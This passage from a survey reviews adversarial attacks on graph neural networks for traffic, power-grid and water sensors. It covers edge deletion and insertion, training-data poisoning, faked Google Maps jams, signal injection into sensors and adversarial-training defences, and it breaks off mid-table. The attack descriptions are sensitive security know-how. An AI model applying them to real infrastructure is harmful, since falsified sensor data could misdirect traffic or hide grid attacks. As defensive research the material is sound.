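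Diao, Wu and colleagues tested TASAR against two existing defences on HDM05 and NTU. It succeeded in 3% to 20% of cases against TRADES, a type of adversarial training, and in 20% to 100% against BEAT, which adds small randomised networks to a trained classifier. TASAR was not designed to defeat either defence.

Chang and colleagues ran an adaptive attack against classifiers protected by randomised smoothing. The noise makes each gradient unreliable, but an attacker who knows about the defence can average the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. The table shows success rates for one classifier on 100STYLE. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM are iterative versions of FGSM, and MI-FGSM also uses momentum.

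| Attack | Ordinary version | Adapted to the noise |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 42.7% | 81.0% |
| I-FGSM | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 82.1% | 81.7% |
| Diffusion attack | 100% | Not adapted |

SMART failed in 57% of cases in the ordinary test but in only 19% once adapted, so the ordinary test made smoothing look much more effective than it was. The adapted attack also distorted the motions more, with variation in bone length rising from 4.0 to 32.6 on Chang and colleagues' measure. A separate check on bone lengths might therefore catch many of these motions, but it would be less useful against the diffusion attack, which had a variation of only 2.9. Chang and colleagues do not report how much smoothing reduced accuracy on unaltered motions.

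## Experiments that alter the training data or the sensor graph

Most attacks on sensor models change the readings and leave the graph alone, because an edge usually stands for a road, a pipe or a cable. But the model only uses a table of numbers describing these connections, which someone with access to the operator's computers could edit without changing anything physical. In a power grid, the true graph changes even in normal use, since operators switch lines on and off.

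### Removing edges from a road map

Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *ADVERSPARSE* (2022), attacked Graph WaveNet by deleting edges from its road map. The attacker looks for the edges whose removal raises the forecast error the most:

maximise L(X, A − (A − I) ∘ Δ; θ), where Δ contains at most l ones

Δ is a table of zeros and ones, and each 1 removes an edge. I is the table with ones on the diagonal, which protects the edge from each sensor to itself. Trying every combination would take too long, so the attack works by approximation:

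1. Treat Δ as a table of ordinary numbers and use gradients to adjust it so that the error rises.
2. Round the result. An entry becomes 1 if it is at least 0.5 and among the l largest, and 0 otherwise.
3. Pull the unrounded table towards the rounded one, and repeat until the two nearly agree.

The table shows the MAE in mph after removing 10% of the edges, or 151 of 1,515 in Los Angeles (METR-LA) and 236 of 2,369 in the Bay Area (PEMS-BAY).

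| Edges removed | METR-LA, 30 min | METR-LA, 60 min | PEMS-BAY, 30 min | PEMS-BAY, 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.68 | 3.05 | 1.31 | 1.57 |
| Random | 2.72 | 3.09 | 1.32 | 1.58 |
| Between sensors with many edges | 2.74 | 3.11 | 1.35 | 1.60 |
| Chosen by the attack | 2.79 | 3.14 | 1.37 | 1.61 |

The 60-minute figures are probably averages over the whole hour, because the error in Los Angeles without an attack is close to the twelve-step average that Wu and colleagues reported and well below their figure for one hour ahead.

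Removing edges chosen by calculation did more damage than removing random ones, but the error never rose by more than 4.5%. False readings at 10% of the Bay Area sensors tripled the error. Removing an edge probably does less harm because it withholds a neighbour's data without adding anything false, and the model still has each sensor's own history. When Wu and colleagues trained a version of Graph WaveNet without any exchange between sensors, its average error in Los Angeles was only 18% higher. A model that loses its edges after training could do worse than that, because its weights were learned with the missing data available.

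Li and colleagues conclude that Graph WaveNet's learned graph can't make up for the lost edges. But they didn't run the attack on a version without the learned graph, so the small rise in error could also mean that the learned graph made up for most of the loss. They compare the attack to a traffic jam caused by blocked roads, but a blocked road changes the speeds that sensors report and leaves the model's graph unchanged.

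### Adding edges at chosen moments

In *Ants* (2024), Ran, Liu and colleagues give each time step its own copy of the graph and let the attacker add edges as well as remove them. The attack first flips a few sensitive edges in every time step to find the steps where this raises the loss most. It then searches those steps for the best edges to change. It may alter up to 30% of the time steps and, in each, 1% of N²/2 edges, where N is the number of nodes.

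This limit is looser than it sounds, because N²/2 is roughly the number of possible sensor pairs, not the number of existing edges. For the 207 sensors in Los Angeles, it would allow 214 changes per time step, while 10% of the existing edges is 151.

Ran and colleagues attacked three models that forecast vehicle counts on Californian highways. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the attack roughly doubled the mean absolute error.

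| Model | PeMSD8, no attack | PeMSD8, attacked | PeMSD4, no attack | PeMSD4, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTGCN | 19.0 | 38.3 | 23.9 | 42.0 |
| ASTGCN | 18.8 | 40.4 | 23.1 | 43.4 |
| STSGCN | 17.3 | 40.4 | 21.3 | 44.1 |

The attack also changed the label of 94.5% of skeleton clips on average, across three models and two datasets. Against ST-GCN, it altered an average of 19 edges in 8 of the 300 frames. An attacker who didn't know the model's weights, but had the training data and knew the type of model, could train a smaller copy and use it to design the attack. Attacks made this way did 81% to 83% as much damage to traffic forecasts and fooled the skeleton models 72% to 80% of the time.

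These results show that the models are sensitive to changes in their graph, but the proposed threat is implausible. Ran and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hijack the channel between the sensors and the server and rewrite the edges there. An operator does not need to send the graph over that channel. Roads and bones are connected in the same way at every time step, so the server can keep its own copy of the graph and ignore any other. An attacker who controls the channel could also falsify the readings directly, which Ran and colleagues rule out in their tests.

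### Bending a learned graph or shifting attention

Graph WaveNet and the GDN detector for water plants learn their graphs during training, so false training data could change the edges. Suppose Graph WaveNet scores the influence of sensors 1 to 5 on sensor 3 in the five-sensor line as 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 7%, 18%, 50%, 18% and 7%. A 15 mph error at sensor 1 then shifts the weighted average at sensor 3 by about 1 mph.

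Suppose the attacker makes sensor 1 imitate sensor 3 throughout the training period, and the model raises sensor 1's score to 2. Its share grows to 35%, and the same false 15 mph moves the average by 5.2 mph, so the attacker has built an edge to use later. This follows from how such models learn, but it is not an experimental result. The poisoning experiments described below used a model without a graph, a graph copied from the wiring of a power grid, and graphs whose edges are recorded events.

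With attention, the attacker doesn't need access to the training data, because a false reading at sensor 1 could itself raise the score from 0 to 2. The shares add up to 1, so the correct readings would lose weight. The shift ends once the false reading leaves the model's input.

The evidence that shifted attention weights add to the damage is indirect. ASTGCN is MSTGCN with attention added, and the edge attack by Ran and colleagues raised its MAE by about 12% more than MSTGCN's on both datasets. Zhu and colleagues also found larger changes in the forecasts of a model with attention. But Ran and colleagues changed edges, not readings, and neither study separates the effect of the shifted weights from that of the false data. A direct test would be to compute the attention weights from the true readings, hold them fixed, and feed in the false readings. If the damage fell, the difference would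 be due to the shift in the weights.

### Computing false training data

Poisoning is harder to compute than an attack on a trained model, because a change to the data has no effect until somebody trains on it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, write it as one problem inside another:

minimise |S(x) − y*| subject to ‖x − x̄‖ ≤ δ

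Here x̄ is the true training data, x is the altered data, and δ limits the difference between them. S(x) is the model that results from training on x, and y* is the model the attacker wants the operator to have, such as a classifier that mistakes trucks for bikes. The attacker works out which small change to the data would bring the trained model closer to y*, makes that change, and repeats the process.

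Ordinary gradients can fail here because many traffic models have constraints, such as a minimum and maximum length for a green light. These constraints can make the direction in which the trained model shifts change abruptly as the data change. Wang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who starts at x = 0 and wants to maximise x + 2|x|. The function has no single slope at zero, but it rises by 3 for each unit to the right and by 1 for each unit to the left, so the attacker should move right. The method Wang and colleagues propose uses these one-sided slopes.

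The study simulated an attack on a support vector machine, a simple classifier, that detects lane changes. The model had no graph, and the attacker knew both the model and all its training data. The study is more relevant here for pointing out that many traffic services collect data from phones and vehicles, so any user can submit false trajectories without breaking into roadside equipment.

For graph-based forecasters, Zhang cites *Transferability in Data Poisoning Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (2025), by Wang, Wang, Hong and Ban, as showing that poisoning transfers between models of different design. The meaning of this result depends on how poisoning is defined, and traffic researchers use the term loosely. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun describe their attack as poisoning one sensor, although it alters the input of a trained model. Wang and colleagues also use the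 term for the attacks by Zhu and colleagues and by Liu, Liu and Jiang, which do not alter training either.

Zhang cites the result to support surrogate attacks on models already in use. Corrupted training data that damaged every forecaster trained on them would be more serious, because switching to a different model would not help.

### Grid detectors trained on undetected attacks

Training data can also be poisoned unintentionally. If a power-grid detector misses an attack, the operator may label the false readings as normal and later train a new detector on them. Takiddin and colleagues simulated this by replacing 10%, 20% or 30% of the normal training samples with attacks labelled as normal. The attacks included randomly changing readings by up to 5% and replaying earlier ones.

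The study compared several detectors with its own graph autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal readings and raises an alarm when it reproduces new ones badly. The table shows results on simulated grids for this model, an earlier graph detector that learns from labelled examples, and a support vector machine. Each cell lists three figures, for 0%, 10% and 30% poisoned samples.

| Detector and grid | Attacks detected (%) | False alarms (%) |
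|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, 14 buses | 64.2 / 58.0 / 39.7 | 38.6 / 44.7 / 62.6 |
| Earlier graph detector, 14 buses | 89.7 / 87.4 / 79.5 | 7.9 / 10.3 / 18.5 |
| Graph autoencoder, 14 buses | 93.2 / 92.6 / 90.0 | 5.0 / 5.6 / 8.4 |
| Earlier graph detector, 118 buses | 96.1 / 94.3 / 87.2 | 2.6 / 4.4 / 11.1 |
| Graph autoencoder, 118 buses | 99.1 / 98.8 / 97.5 | 0.3 / 0.7 / 2.2 |

The graph autoencoder lost at most 3.2 percentage points of detection, compared with about 9 to 10 for the earlier graph detector. The comparison doesn't show which feature of the autoencoder helped. The earlier detector may have lost more partly because it also trained on correctly labelled attacks of the same types, so similar readings had contradictory labels.

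The 30% poisoning level is probably far too high. Takiddin and colleagues justify it by noting that existing detectors miss roughly 10% to 31% of attacks, but the share of mislabelled data also depends on how common attacks are. If 10% of all samples are attacks and the detector misses 30% of them, only about 3% of the data labelled normal is mislabelled. Even at 10% poisoning, the earlier graph detector lost only about 2 points.

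All the detectors also raised more false alarms, which is also strange, because a detector that has learned to accept some attacks as normal should raise fewer alarms of every kind. With 30% poisoning, the support vector machine flagged normal readings more often than attacks, so reversing its answers would have improved it. Takiddin and colleagues attribute the missed attacks to a shift in the boundary between normal and abnormal, but this doesn't explain the extra false alarms.

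Ordinary changes to the grid affected detection about as much as poisoning did. Takiddin and colleagues generated ten wiring layouts for each size of grid and always tested on layouts that the detector had not seen. When the earlier graph detector trained on one 14-bus layout instead of seven, its detection rate without poisoning fell 7.6 points, from 89.7% to 82.1%, compared with a loss of 5.7 points from 20% poisoning.

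The results measure the effect of careless labelling, since nobody chose these samples to maximize harm. An attacker who computed the false data to damage a particular detector might do more harm with fewer samples.

### Graphs whose edges are events

In a social network, an edge can be an event, such as a message from one user to another at a certain time. The edges are then the data, and an attacker can add one by sending a message. Jeon, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults*, poisoned models that predict who will interact with whom. Their attacker has no access to the target model but has the full training history, and uses it to train a surrogate. The attack selects users who are quickly gaining contacts or who connect separate groups. It then deletes events to which the surrogate assigns a high probability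 and inserts ones to which it assigns a low probability.

The attack lowered the mean reciprocal rank by up to 35.55%. This score is the average of 1 divided by the rank the model gives the correct partner, so a correct partner in second place counts as 0.5. The result doesn't carry over to a fixed sensor graph, because a roadside sensor produces speeds rather than edges, and falsifying its speeds doesn't change a road map that the operator has stored separately.

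### Access, duration and retraining

The table compares what each kind of attack requires and how it ends. The entries are inferred from how the models work, because none of these studies tracked an attack through several rounds of retraining.

| What the attacker changes | Access needed | How long the effect lasts | Effect of retraining on fresh, correct data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings in use, including any shift in attention | Some sensors or their data links | Until the false readings leave the input | Makes the computed changes less accurate, but the model stays vulnerable |
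| Training data, including any effect on a learned graph | Sensors or user accounts during data collection, or the stored data | Until the operator replaces the model | Removes the effect if no false data remain |
| The stored graph | Permission to edit the operator's files | Until someone corrects the file | Lets the model adapt to the wrong graph, but doesn't repair it |
| The graph sent with each input | Control of the data link, and a server that accepts the graph it receives | Until the attacker stops | Doesn't stop the attacker from sending a false graph |

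Zhu and colleagues recommend frequent retraining, but an operator who retrains on recent readings may also train on false readings from an undetected attack, as in the scenario that Takiddin and colleagues simulated.

A short training window makes this worse. One week of false readings from a sensor would be 6% of that sensor's data in a four-month training set like METR-LA, but 23% if the operator trained only on the latest 30 days. But the false week would drop out of the shorter window sooner if the attacker had stopped.

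## Physical demonstrations of false sensor data

In most of the attacks described so far, researchers wrote the false readings into recorded or simulated data. In physical demonstrations, an artist made Google Maps show a nonexistent traffic jam, and researchers have falsified the output of real sensors with electromagnetic interference. Navigation services use GNNs, but none of these demonstrations targeted a live system known to run one.

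### The cart of phones

Simon Weckert, an artist in Berlin, pulled a handcart of 99 phones running Google Maps through the city. On the map, the streets he walked along turned from green to red, the colour for heavy congestion, although there was no jam. He published a video of the walk in February 2020, and CarAdvice dates the walk itself to 2019. He told Android Authority in an interview for *One year, 99 phones* (2020) that he was keeping the exact date secret so that Google could not retaliate against the accounts he had borrowed.

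Most of the details come from Weckert. According to 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams*, the map did not change if he stood still, and he often had to walk the same street more than once. When another vehicle using Google Maps drove past, the street went back to normal on the map. 9to5Google at first warned that the video might be fake, but Google's reply treated it as real and confirmed that the company normally treats a large number of devices running Maps in one place as proof of a jam. Android Authority reports that other people have since repeated the trick, in one case with only 20 phones.

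The effect on drivers is much less certain. In *Google Maps Hacks*, the work's web page, Ahlert (2020) presents the red street as affecting the physical world by directing cars to another route. The evidence is what Weckert called his "subjective feeling" in Vice's *This man created traffic jams on Google Maps using a red wagon*. He spent an hour or two at each spot and thought this was enough to change the traffic there.

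The phones really were moving at walking pace, but Google Maps mistook them for 99 slow cars. A check for impossible speeds would not have caught this mistake, but data from a single real car was apparently enough to catch it. Crowds can cause the same mistake by accident. Weckert got the idea at a May Day demonstration, where Google Maps showed a huge traffic jam around him although there were no cars nearby.

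Zhu and colleagues cite the cart as a sign that adversarial attacks on commercial traffic services are possible, but acknowledge that it is unclear which model Google Maps uses. The colours on the map show current traffic, not a forecast. Google's partner DeepMind described a GNN for Google Maps in September 2020, months after the video appeared. Lange and Perez (2020) explain in *Traffic prediction with advanced Graph Neural Networks* that live data provide the picture of current traffic, while the GNN predicts travel times for later in a driver's trip. The cart therefore shows that misleading data can get into the live picture, which the forecasts also use, but not that anyone fooled a forecasting model. Weckert also didn't compute his false jam to exploit a particular model, so it was cruder than the adversarial examples in the simulations.

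### GNNs in navigation services

Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues (2021), in *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps*, describe the GNN that Google put into service. It works as follows:

1. The system divides roads into supersegments, which are chains of about 20 connected road segments. A segment is 50 to 100 metres long on average. Each supersegment is a separate graph with one node per segment.
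2. For every segment, the model receives live speeds and travel times from the previous 34 minutes, along with averages from the past 17 weeks for that time of day and day of the week.
3. Separate GNNs predict the travel time across the supersegment for a car that enters it now or in 10, 20, 30 or 60 minutes.
4. For a whole route, the system goes through the supersegments in order. The predicted time for one stretch determines which forecasts it uses for the next.

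The GNN replaced linear models that treated each road segment in isolation. In Sydney, it produced over 40% fewer arrival-time predictions with errors above a set threshold. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues note that Baidu Maps also uses GNNs to predict traffic.

This design differs from the forecasters in the simulated attacks, which take readings from fixed sensors across a large network. A false live speed can directly affect only the supersegments whose graphs include that road. But the error can still carry over to the rest of a route. If false data add ten minutes to the first stretch, the system will use the next stretch's forecast for ten minutes later.

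A false jam could fill the 34 minutes of live data fairly easily, since Weckert spent longer than that on each street. The 17-week averages are harder to change because one false day shifts the average for its weekday by only a seventeenth of the error. An error of 30 km/h would move it by less than 2 km/h. These are inferences from the published design, not results of an attack on it.

Google's undated documentation for a newer service, Roads Management Insights, describes a similar mix of live and historical data, along with reports from users and local transport departments. Short routes depend mostly on live data, while the distant parts of long routes rely more on historical patterns. A false jam would therefore matter most for roads that a driver is about to reach. The documentation links to the 2020 announcement of the GNN but doesn't specify which model is used today.

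In the simulations, the attacker replaces a sensor's reading, but someone who brings extra phones to a street can only add to the data from real cars. Weckert's jam disappeared when one car drove past, so a false jam might be difficult to maintain on a busy road.

### Interference with analogue sensors

Water plants, power grids and many roads rely on fixed sensors, and an attacker might interfere with a sensor's electrical signal before a computer records it. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019) surveys research on such attacks, which exploit imperfections in the sensor or in its connection to the computer. The attacker doesn't have to break into any software, so passwords and encryption applied later don't protect against a reading that is already false.

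Analogue signals are often weak, at a few thousandths of a volt, which makes them more susceptible to interference than digital signals. *Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Differential Signaling* (2022) describes research in which interference disturbed heart measurements and made implanted devices deliver inappropriate shocks. *Sensor Security* (2022) lists a 2013 attack on a defibrillator's analogue sensor. The heart research shows that a false reading can cause a harmful action, although no neural network or sensor graph processed the reading.

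The more precisely an attacker can control a sensor's reading, the more useful interference would be for creating an adversarial example. *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen, 2019) distinguishes several goals, from disrupting a sensor to making it report a precise waveform of the attacker's choice. To carry out a PGD attack, the attacker must produce specific values at specific times. An attacker who can only disrupt a sensor produces something closer to random noise, and in the single-sensor attack on traffic forecasts, random noise did far less damage than computed changes.

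*Sensor Security* describes an even cruder outcome, in which a strong false signal pushes the sensor to its limit, so it stops responding to real changes. The operator loses that sensor's data, but software can easily detect a reading stuck at its maximum.

### Road sensors and traffic lights

The most common road sensor is the inductive loop, a coil in the pavement that detects vehicles passing over it. Zhang states that interference from a distance can make a loop report a vehicle that isn't there or miss one that is, and uses this to justify assuming an attacker who can report any physically plausible value. The preprint supports the claim with three peer-reviewed papers by Foo Kune and colleagues (2013), Tu and colleagues (2019), and Youqian Zhang and Kasper Rasmussen (2020). Judging by their titles, these papers deal with analogue sensors in general, temperature-based control systems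 and the detection of interference, so they are stronger evidence that interference can falsify sensor readings in general than that it can falsify readings from road loops.

More specific work on loops is recent. In *Exploring Sensor Threats and Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Traffic Controllers*, Al Faruque, Moghaddas and colleagues (2026) call them "concerningly vulnerable" to new cyber and physical attacks. According to a project summary of the same title from UC ITS, the University of California's transport research institute, there had been no earlier research on physical stealth attacks at intersections. The project ran from 2023 to 2025 and planned to study attacks on loops and traffic lights and estimate their wider effects with traffic simulations.

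The thesis *Securing Intelligent Intersections* (University of California, Irvine) simulated an intersection that combined loops with cameras in clear weather, heavy rain and heavy fog. The simulated attacker added false vehicle detections and suppressed real ones. At its most intense, the attack reduced the number of vehicles getting through by up to 30%, so the cameras did not fully make up for the false loop data.

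An attacker who can cause false detections at a loop would still have to turn them into a believable time series. The forecasters in the simulated attacks mostly receive values for five-minute intervals. If 100 vehicles cross a loop in that time, one false detection changes the count by only 1%. To imitate a jam, the attacker would have to alter many detections and coordinate them across several loops, which is much harder than adding one phantom vehicle.

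An attacker who took over the sensor's data link would avoid this problem. Roads & Bridges' *Vulnerability analysis and defense framework* reports that an Argentinian security expert hacked New York City's wireless vehicle-detection system. The flaws he found would have let anyone take complete control of the devices and send fake data to the traffic control system. This is the most direct evidence that an attacker could get the kind of access the traffic simulations assume, though it comes from a brief trade-press account.

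*Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks* (2020) notes that roadside equipment usually sits on a local network behind a firewall, so tampering with it requires conspicuous physical access. Attackers can instead send false data from vehicles that report their position and speed to traffic lights. Chen and colleagues (2018) studied this threat to I-SIG, a system that uses such reports to control signals. According to The Register (2018), they concluded that false data from a single vehicle could cause congestion, even if the vehicle was parked near the intersection. Shen, Wan and colleagues, a group that includes Chen, describe the possible congestion as severe.

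Zhang makes a stronger claim, that spoofed data "have already driven signal control into congestion", and cites Chen and colleagues' study and Weckert's cart. The cart is weak evidence for this, because it changed the colour of streets on a map and did not involve traffic lights.

### From a sensor to a harmful decision

For an attack on a sensor graph to cause harm, the attacker has to gain control of some data, produce readings that the system accepts, and make the model's output wrong. A person or an automatic system then has to act on that output. The table shows the evidence for each step.

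| Link | Evidence from real equipment | Evidence from simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Control of a data source | Phones in Berlin, wireless road sensors in New York, analogue sensors exposed to interference | Most studies assume it |
| False data that the system accepts | A false jam on Google Maps, false heart measurements | Computed readings that resemble a jam or pass a power grid's residual test |
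| Wrong output from a GNN | A misplaced alarm in data from a real water network | Wrong traffic forecasts, missed faults and false alarms |
| Harmful decision | Inappropriate shocks from a heart device | Fewer vehicles getting through an intersection |

No demonstration covers all four links in a chain that includes a GNN. Weckert's cart covers the first two, and possibly the last if drivers changed their routes. The heart research goes from a false measurement to a harmful action, but doesn't involve a GNN.

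In WADI, a research water network, false data from a real sensor caused the GNN-based detector GDN to raise an alarm at a valve, which was the wrong device. This is the closest any case comes to a physical attack on a GNN. However, the researchers ran GDN on recorded data, nobody had designed the false readings to fool it, and no one acted on the result.

None of these cases is a documented attack on a GNN in live use. That is only weak evidence that such attacks haven't happened. Weckert published a video of his demonstration, but someone who clears a road for personal gain has no reason to do so.

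Simulations also leave it uncertain whether a false forecast would divert drivers. In Zhang's freeway example, the true speed was 68 mph and the false readings lowered the forecast to 31. Zhang reports that the attack increased the travel time on a five-mile corridor by 26%, "enough to trigger rerouting". But a drop from 68 to 31 mph would more than double the travel time, from 4.4 to 9.7 minutes. The 26% matches a forecast of 54 mph, which Zhang obtained from a model trained on this type of attack. The false delay is only about 70 seconds for that model, and more than five minutes for the undefended one. Zhang did not run a route planner, and a false delay of 70 seconds would change the fastest route only if another route were less than 70 seconds slower.

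## Trials of adversarial training

Adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacked inputs, is the defence that researchers have tested most often on traffic forecasters. It works well against attacks like those used in training but much less reliably against others, and unlike a certificate, it doesn't guarantee robustness.

### A minimum over weights of a maximum over attacks

Liu, Zhang and Liu write adversarial training for a sensor network as

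min_θ Σₜ max_{X′ₜ} L(F_θ(X′ₜ), Yₜ)

F_θ is the forecaster with weights θ, X′ₜ is the table of attacked readings at time t, Yₜ contains the speeds that followed, and L is the error. The inner maximum covers every attack that alters at most η sensors and moves no reading by more than ε. The outer minimum looks for the weights that perform best against the worst of these attacks. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so training approximates it:

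1. Take a batch of recorded readings and the speeds that followed them.
2. Choose the sensors to attack.
3. Run PGD on those sensors against the current weights.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the error on the attacked readings.
5. Repeat with the next batch, computing a new attack because the weights have changed.

With five PGD steps, each batch takes six gradient calculations instead of one.

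Adversarial training comes from image classification and has to be adapted for forecasting. A live attacker needs surrogate labels because the future speeds are not yet known. Recorded training data includes those speeds, so Liu, Liu and Jiang used them to compute their training attacks. Training also has to cover many possible sets of attacker-controlled sensors, so the second step chooses a new set each time.

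The biggest difference is that a forecast has no class boundary. A slightly altered picture of a 7 is still a 7, but if the speed at sensor 3 on the five-sensor line really drops from 60 to 50 mph, the correct forecast usually drops too. Adversarial training pairs a false 50 with the speeds that followed a true 60, so the model learns to rely less on sensor 3. It can rely more on sensors 2 and 4, as long as their readings are correct. If each training attack alters a random 10% of sensors, both neighbours are correct about 81% of the time.

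### The 2022 trial on PEMS-BAY

Liu, Liu and Jiang tested three versions of adversarial training on Graph WaveNet. The first trains the model on PGD attacks at random sensors. The second, their version of Mixup, trains it on a random mixture of normal and attacked samples. The third, AT-TDNS, trains it on attacks at the sensors that their gradient ranking selects. The table shows the MAE in mph.

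| Training | No attack | Random sensors attacked | Sensors with highest PageRank | Sensors with most edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.03 | 6.15 | 6.16 | 6.15 |
| Adversarial, random sensors | 2.12 | 2.54 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Mixup | 2.31 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 2.78 |
| AT-TDNS | 2.09 | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.45 |

The attack added about 4.1 mph to the error of the ordinary model but only about 0.4 mph to that of AT-TDNS. On normal data, AT-TDNS had a 3% higher error than the ordinary model. Most of the benefit came from adversarial training itself, since training on random sensors did nearly as well as training on ranked ones. Liu, Liu and Jiang also tried a penalty on large weights, which their Theorem 1 might suggest, but it did not stop the attack.

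What these results show depends on whether Liu, Liu and Jiang recomputed the attacks for each defended model. If they computed the false readings once, on the ordinary model, and reused them, the table would show only that the defended models resist attacks designed for the ordinary model. They probably recomputed them, because the figures for the ordinary model come from their white-box tests, in which the attacker knows the model under attack. However, the paper describes how they made the attacks only for training, not for testing.

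The table also omits the paper's strongest attack, PGD at the ranked sensors, which had raised the ordinary model's error to 6.47 mph. AT-TDNS trains on this attack, so it would probably have done well, but the other two versions might not have.

### Leaving out data at random

Dropout and its variants, which leave out part of the data or graph during training, need less computation than adversarial training because they require no attacks. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, leaving out 30% of the sensor data, nodes or edges reduced the damage from their query-based attack in 10 of the 18 combinations of forecaster, city and dropout method, and increased it in the other 8.

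Dropout of sensor data, the version the paper recommends, reduced the damage in only three of six cases when the attacker chose sensors with SPSA. It helped in all six when the attacker used PageRank, although the reduction was sometimes small (from 13.0 to 12.3 km/h for T-GCN in Hong Kong).

Some of the largest gains came with a loss of accuracy. Dropout reduced the damage to A3T-GCN in Los Angeles from 12.7 to 3.1 km/h, but the model's accuracy fell to 73%. Leaving out nodes reduced the damage to A3T-GCN in Hong Kong from 32.9 to 11.4 km/h and its accuracy from 89% to 81%. A model that relies less on its input is less affected by false data, but it is also less useful. Dropout prepares a model for missing data, which is a different problem from false data chosen to do harm.

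### How reinforced dynamic adversarial training works

Liu, Zhang and Liu found that training protected the model better when it attacked new sensors chosen at random than when it always attacked those with the most edges or the highest PageRank. Attacking 80% of the sensors worked worse than attacking 10%, and made training unstable. They attribute this to overfitting. Another possible reason is that the model has few correct neighbouring readings to rely on when most readings are false.

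Their method, reinforced dynamic adversarial training (RDAT), learns which sensors to attack. In the first stage, a second neural network, the policy network, learns to make this choice:

1. The policy network reads the recent history of all sensors and summarises each one as a list of numbers, using layers similar to Graph WaveNet's.
2. It picks one sensor at a time, taking the previous pick into account and never picking the same sensor twice, until it has 10% of them.
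3. To score this selection, RDAT adds random changes of up to ε at the chosen sensors and measures the forecaster's error. It does the same for a selection made by the 2022 gradient ranking. The difference between the two errors is the reward.
4. The policy network adjusts its weights so that selections with high rewards become more likely.
5. After several such rounds, RDAT runs PGD at the chosen sensors, trains the forecaster on the result and starts again.

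The comparison in step 3 matters because the forecaster becomes more robust during training. Suppose the policy's selection causes an error of 0.030 early in training and 0.012 later, while the ranked selection causes 0.025 and then 0.010. A reward based on the error alone would fall by more than half, even though the policy's selection is still better than the ranked one. The difference between the two errors stays positive, at 0.005 and then 0.002.

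Random changes save computing time but may identify the wrong sensors, because a sensor where noise does harm is not necessarily one where PGD does the most harm.

In the second stage, RDAT keeps the policy network fixed and trains a new forecaster on PGD attacks at the sensors it selects. Because these sensors keep changing, the forecaster can forget how to cope with earlier attacks. RDAT counters this with self-distillation, in which the forecaster also learns from its own previous version:

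loss = ‖F(X′) − Y‖² + 0.4 · ‖F(X′) − F_prev(X)‖²

F_prev is the forecaster from the previous pass through the training data, and it receives the true readings X. Suppose the true future speed is 60 mph, the current model predicts 50 from the false readings, and F_prev predicts 58 from the true ones. The loss is 100 + 0.4 × 64 = 125.6. The second term pulls the forecast under attack towards what the model would have predicted without an attack.

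### Results and ablations

The tests again used Graph WaveNet, but the attacker controlled 20% of the sensors instead of 10%. The table shows the average MAE over five runs, in mph for PEMS-BAY and vehicles per five minutes for PeMS-D4. TRADES is a form of adversarial training designed for classifiers. Liu, Liu and Jiang had said it could not be applied directly to forecasts, and the later paper doesn't explain how it was adapted.

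| Training | PEMS-BAY, no attack | PEMS-BAY, random sensors | PEMS-BAY, ranked sensors | PeMS-D4, no attack | PeMS-D4, random sensors | PeMS-D4, ranked sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.78 | 6.42 | 7.82 | 22.4 | 84.8 | 106.2 |
| Adversarial, random sensors | 1.89 | 2.19 | 2.20 | 23.7 | 26.2 | 28.1 |
| AT-TDNS | 1.94 | 2.19 | 2.23 | 24.7 | 27.8 | 27.5 |
| TRADES | 1.82 | 2.36 | 2.94 | 22.2 | 30.1 | 37.2 |
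| RDAT | 1.80 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 24.4 | 25.7 | 27.5 |

RDAT had the lowest error under attack in nearly every comparison, but plain adversarial training on random sensors provided most of the protection. On PEMS-BAY, plain training cut the error under attack from 6.42 to 2.19 mph, 96% of RDAT's reduction. About half of RDAT's remaining advantage there came from lower error on normal data, and the other half from better resistance to the attack. On PeMS-D4, the two methods differed by 0.5 vehicles under the random-sensor attack, less than the standard deviation between runs, which was at least 1.0 for each method.

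On PeMS-D4, RDAT raised the normal error of STGCN by 23% and ASTGCN by 28%, compared with 9% for Graph WaveNet. Under the random-sensor attack, it reduced STGCN's error from 88.6 to 41.5, but plain adversarial training reduced it further, to 39.8. ASTGCN's error fell from 111.9 to 57.2, which is still twice the normal level. Liu, Zhang and Liu suggest that Graph WaveNet's learned graph lets it give less weight to vulnerable sensors, but they did not test this.

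Removing any one part of RDAT increased the error under attack, and the increase was largest when the attacked sensors stayed the same throughout training. The policy network did better than random selection. The gradient ranking has no clear advantage over random selection in the table above, although it had a small one in the 2022 trial.

The paper concludes that self-distillation makes training more stable, but its text reports that removing self-distillation reduced the standard deviation by 60% on PEMS-BAY and 27% on PeMS-D4, so "removing" is probably a slip. Full RDAT was not consistently more stable than plain adversarial training. Under the random-sensor attack, its standard deviation was about a third as large for Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY but nearly twice as large for STGCN on PeMS-D4.

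Liu, Zhang and Liu describe their test attacks as white-box, which implies that the attacker knows the defended model. But the attacks used the same ε and method as the training attacks, with only five PGD steps, so an attack with more steps might have done more damage.

### RDAT against false jams

Zhang tested RDAT against the congestion-shaped attack, which imitates a traffic jam on five connected sensors and their neighbours. This test is stricter than the earlier ones because he recomputed the attack for every defended model, with full access to that model. He also trained each forecaster on the attack itself. Each cell in the table shows the error on the attacked corridor with no defence, with RDAT, and with training on the attack.

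| Model | METR-LA (mph) | PEMS-BAY (mph) | PeMS-D4 (vehicles per 5 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
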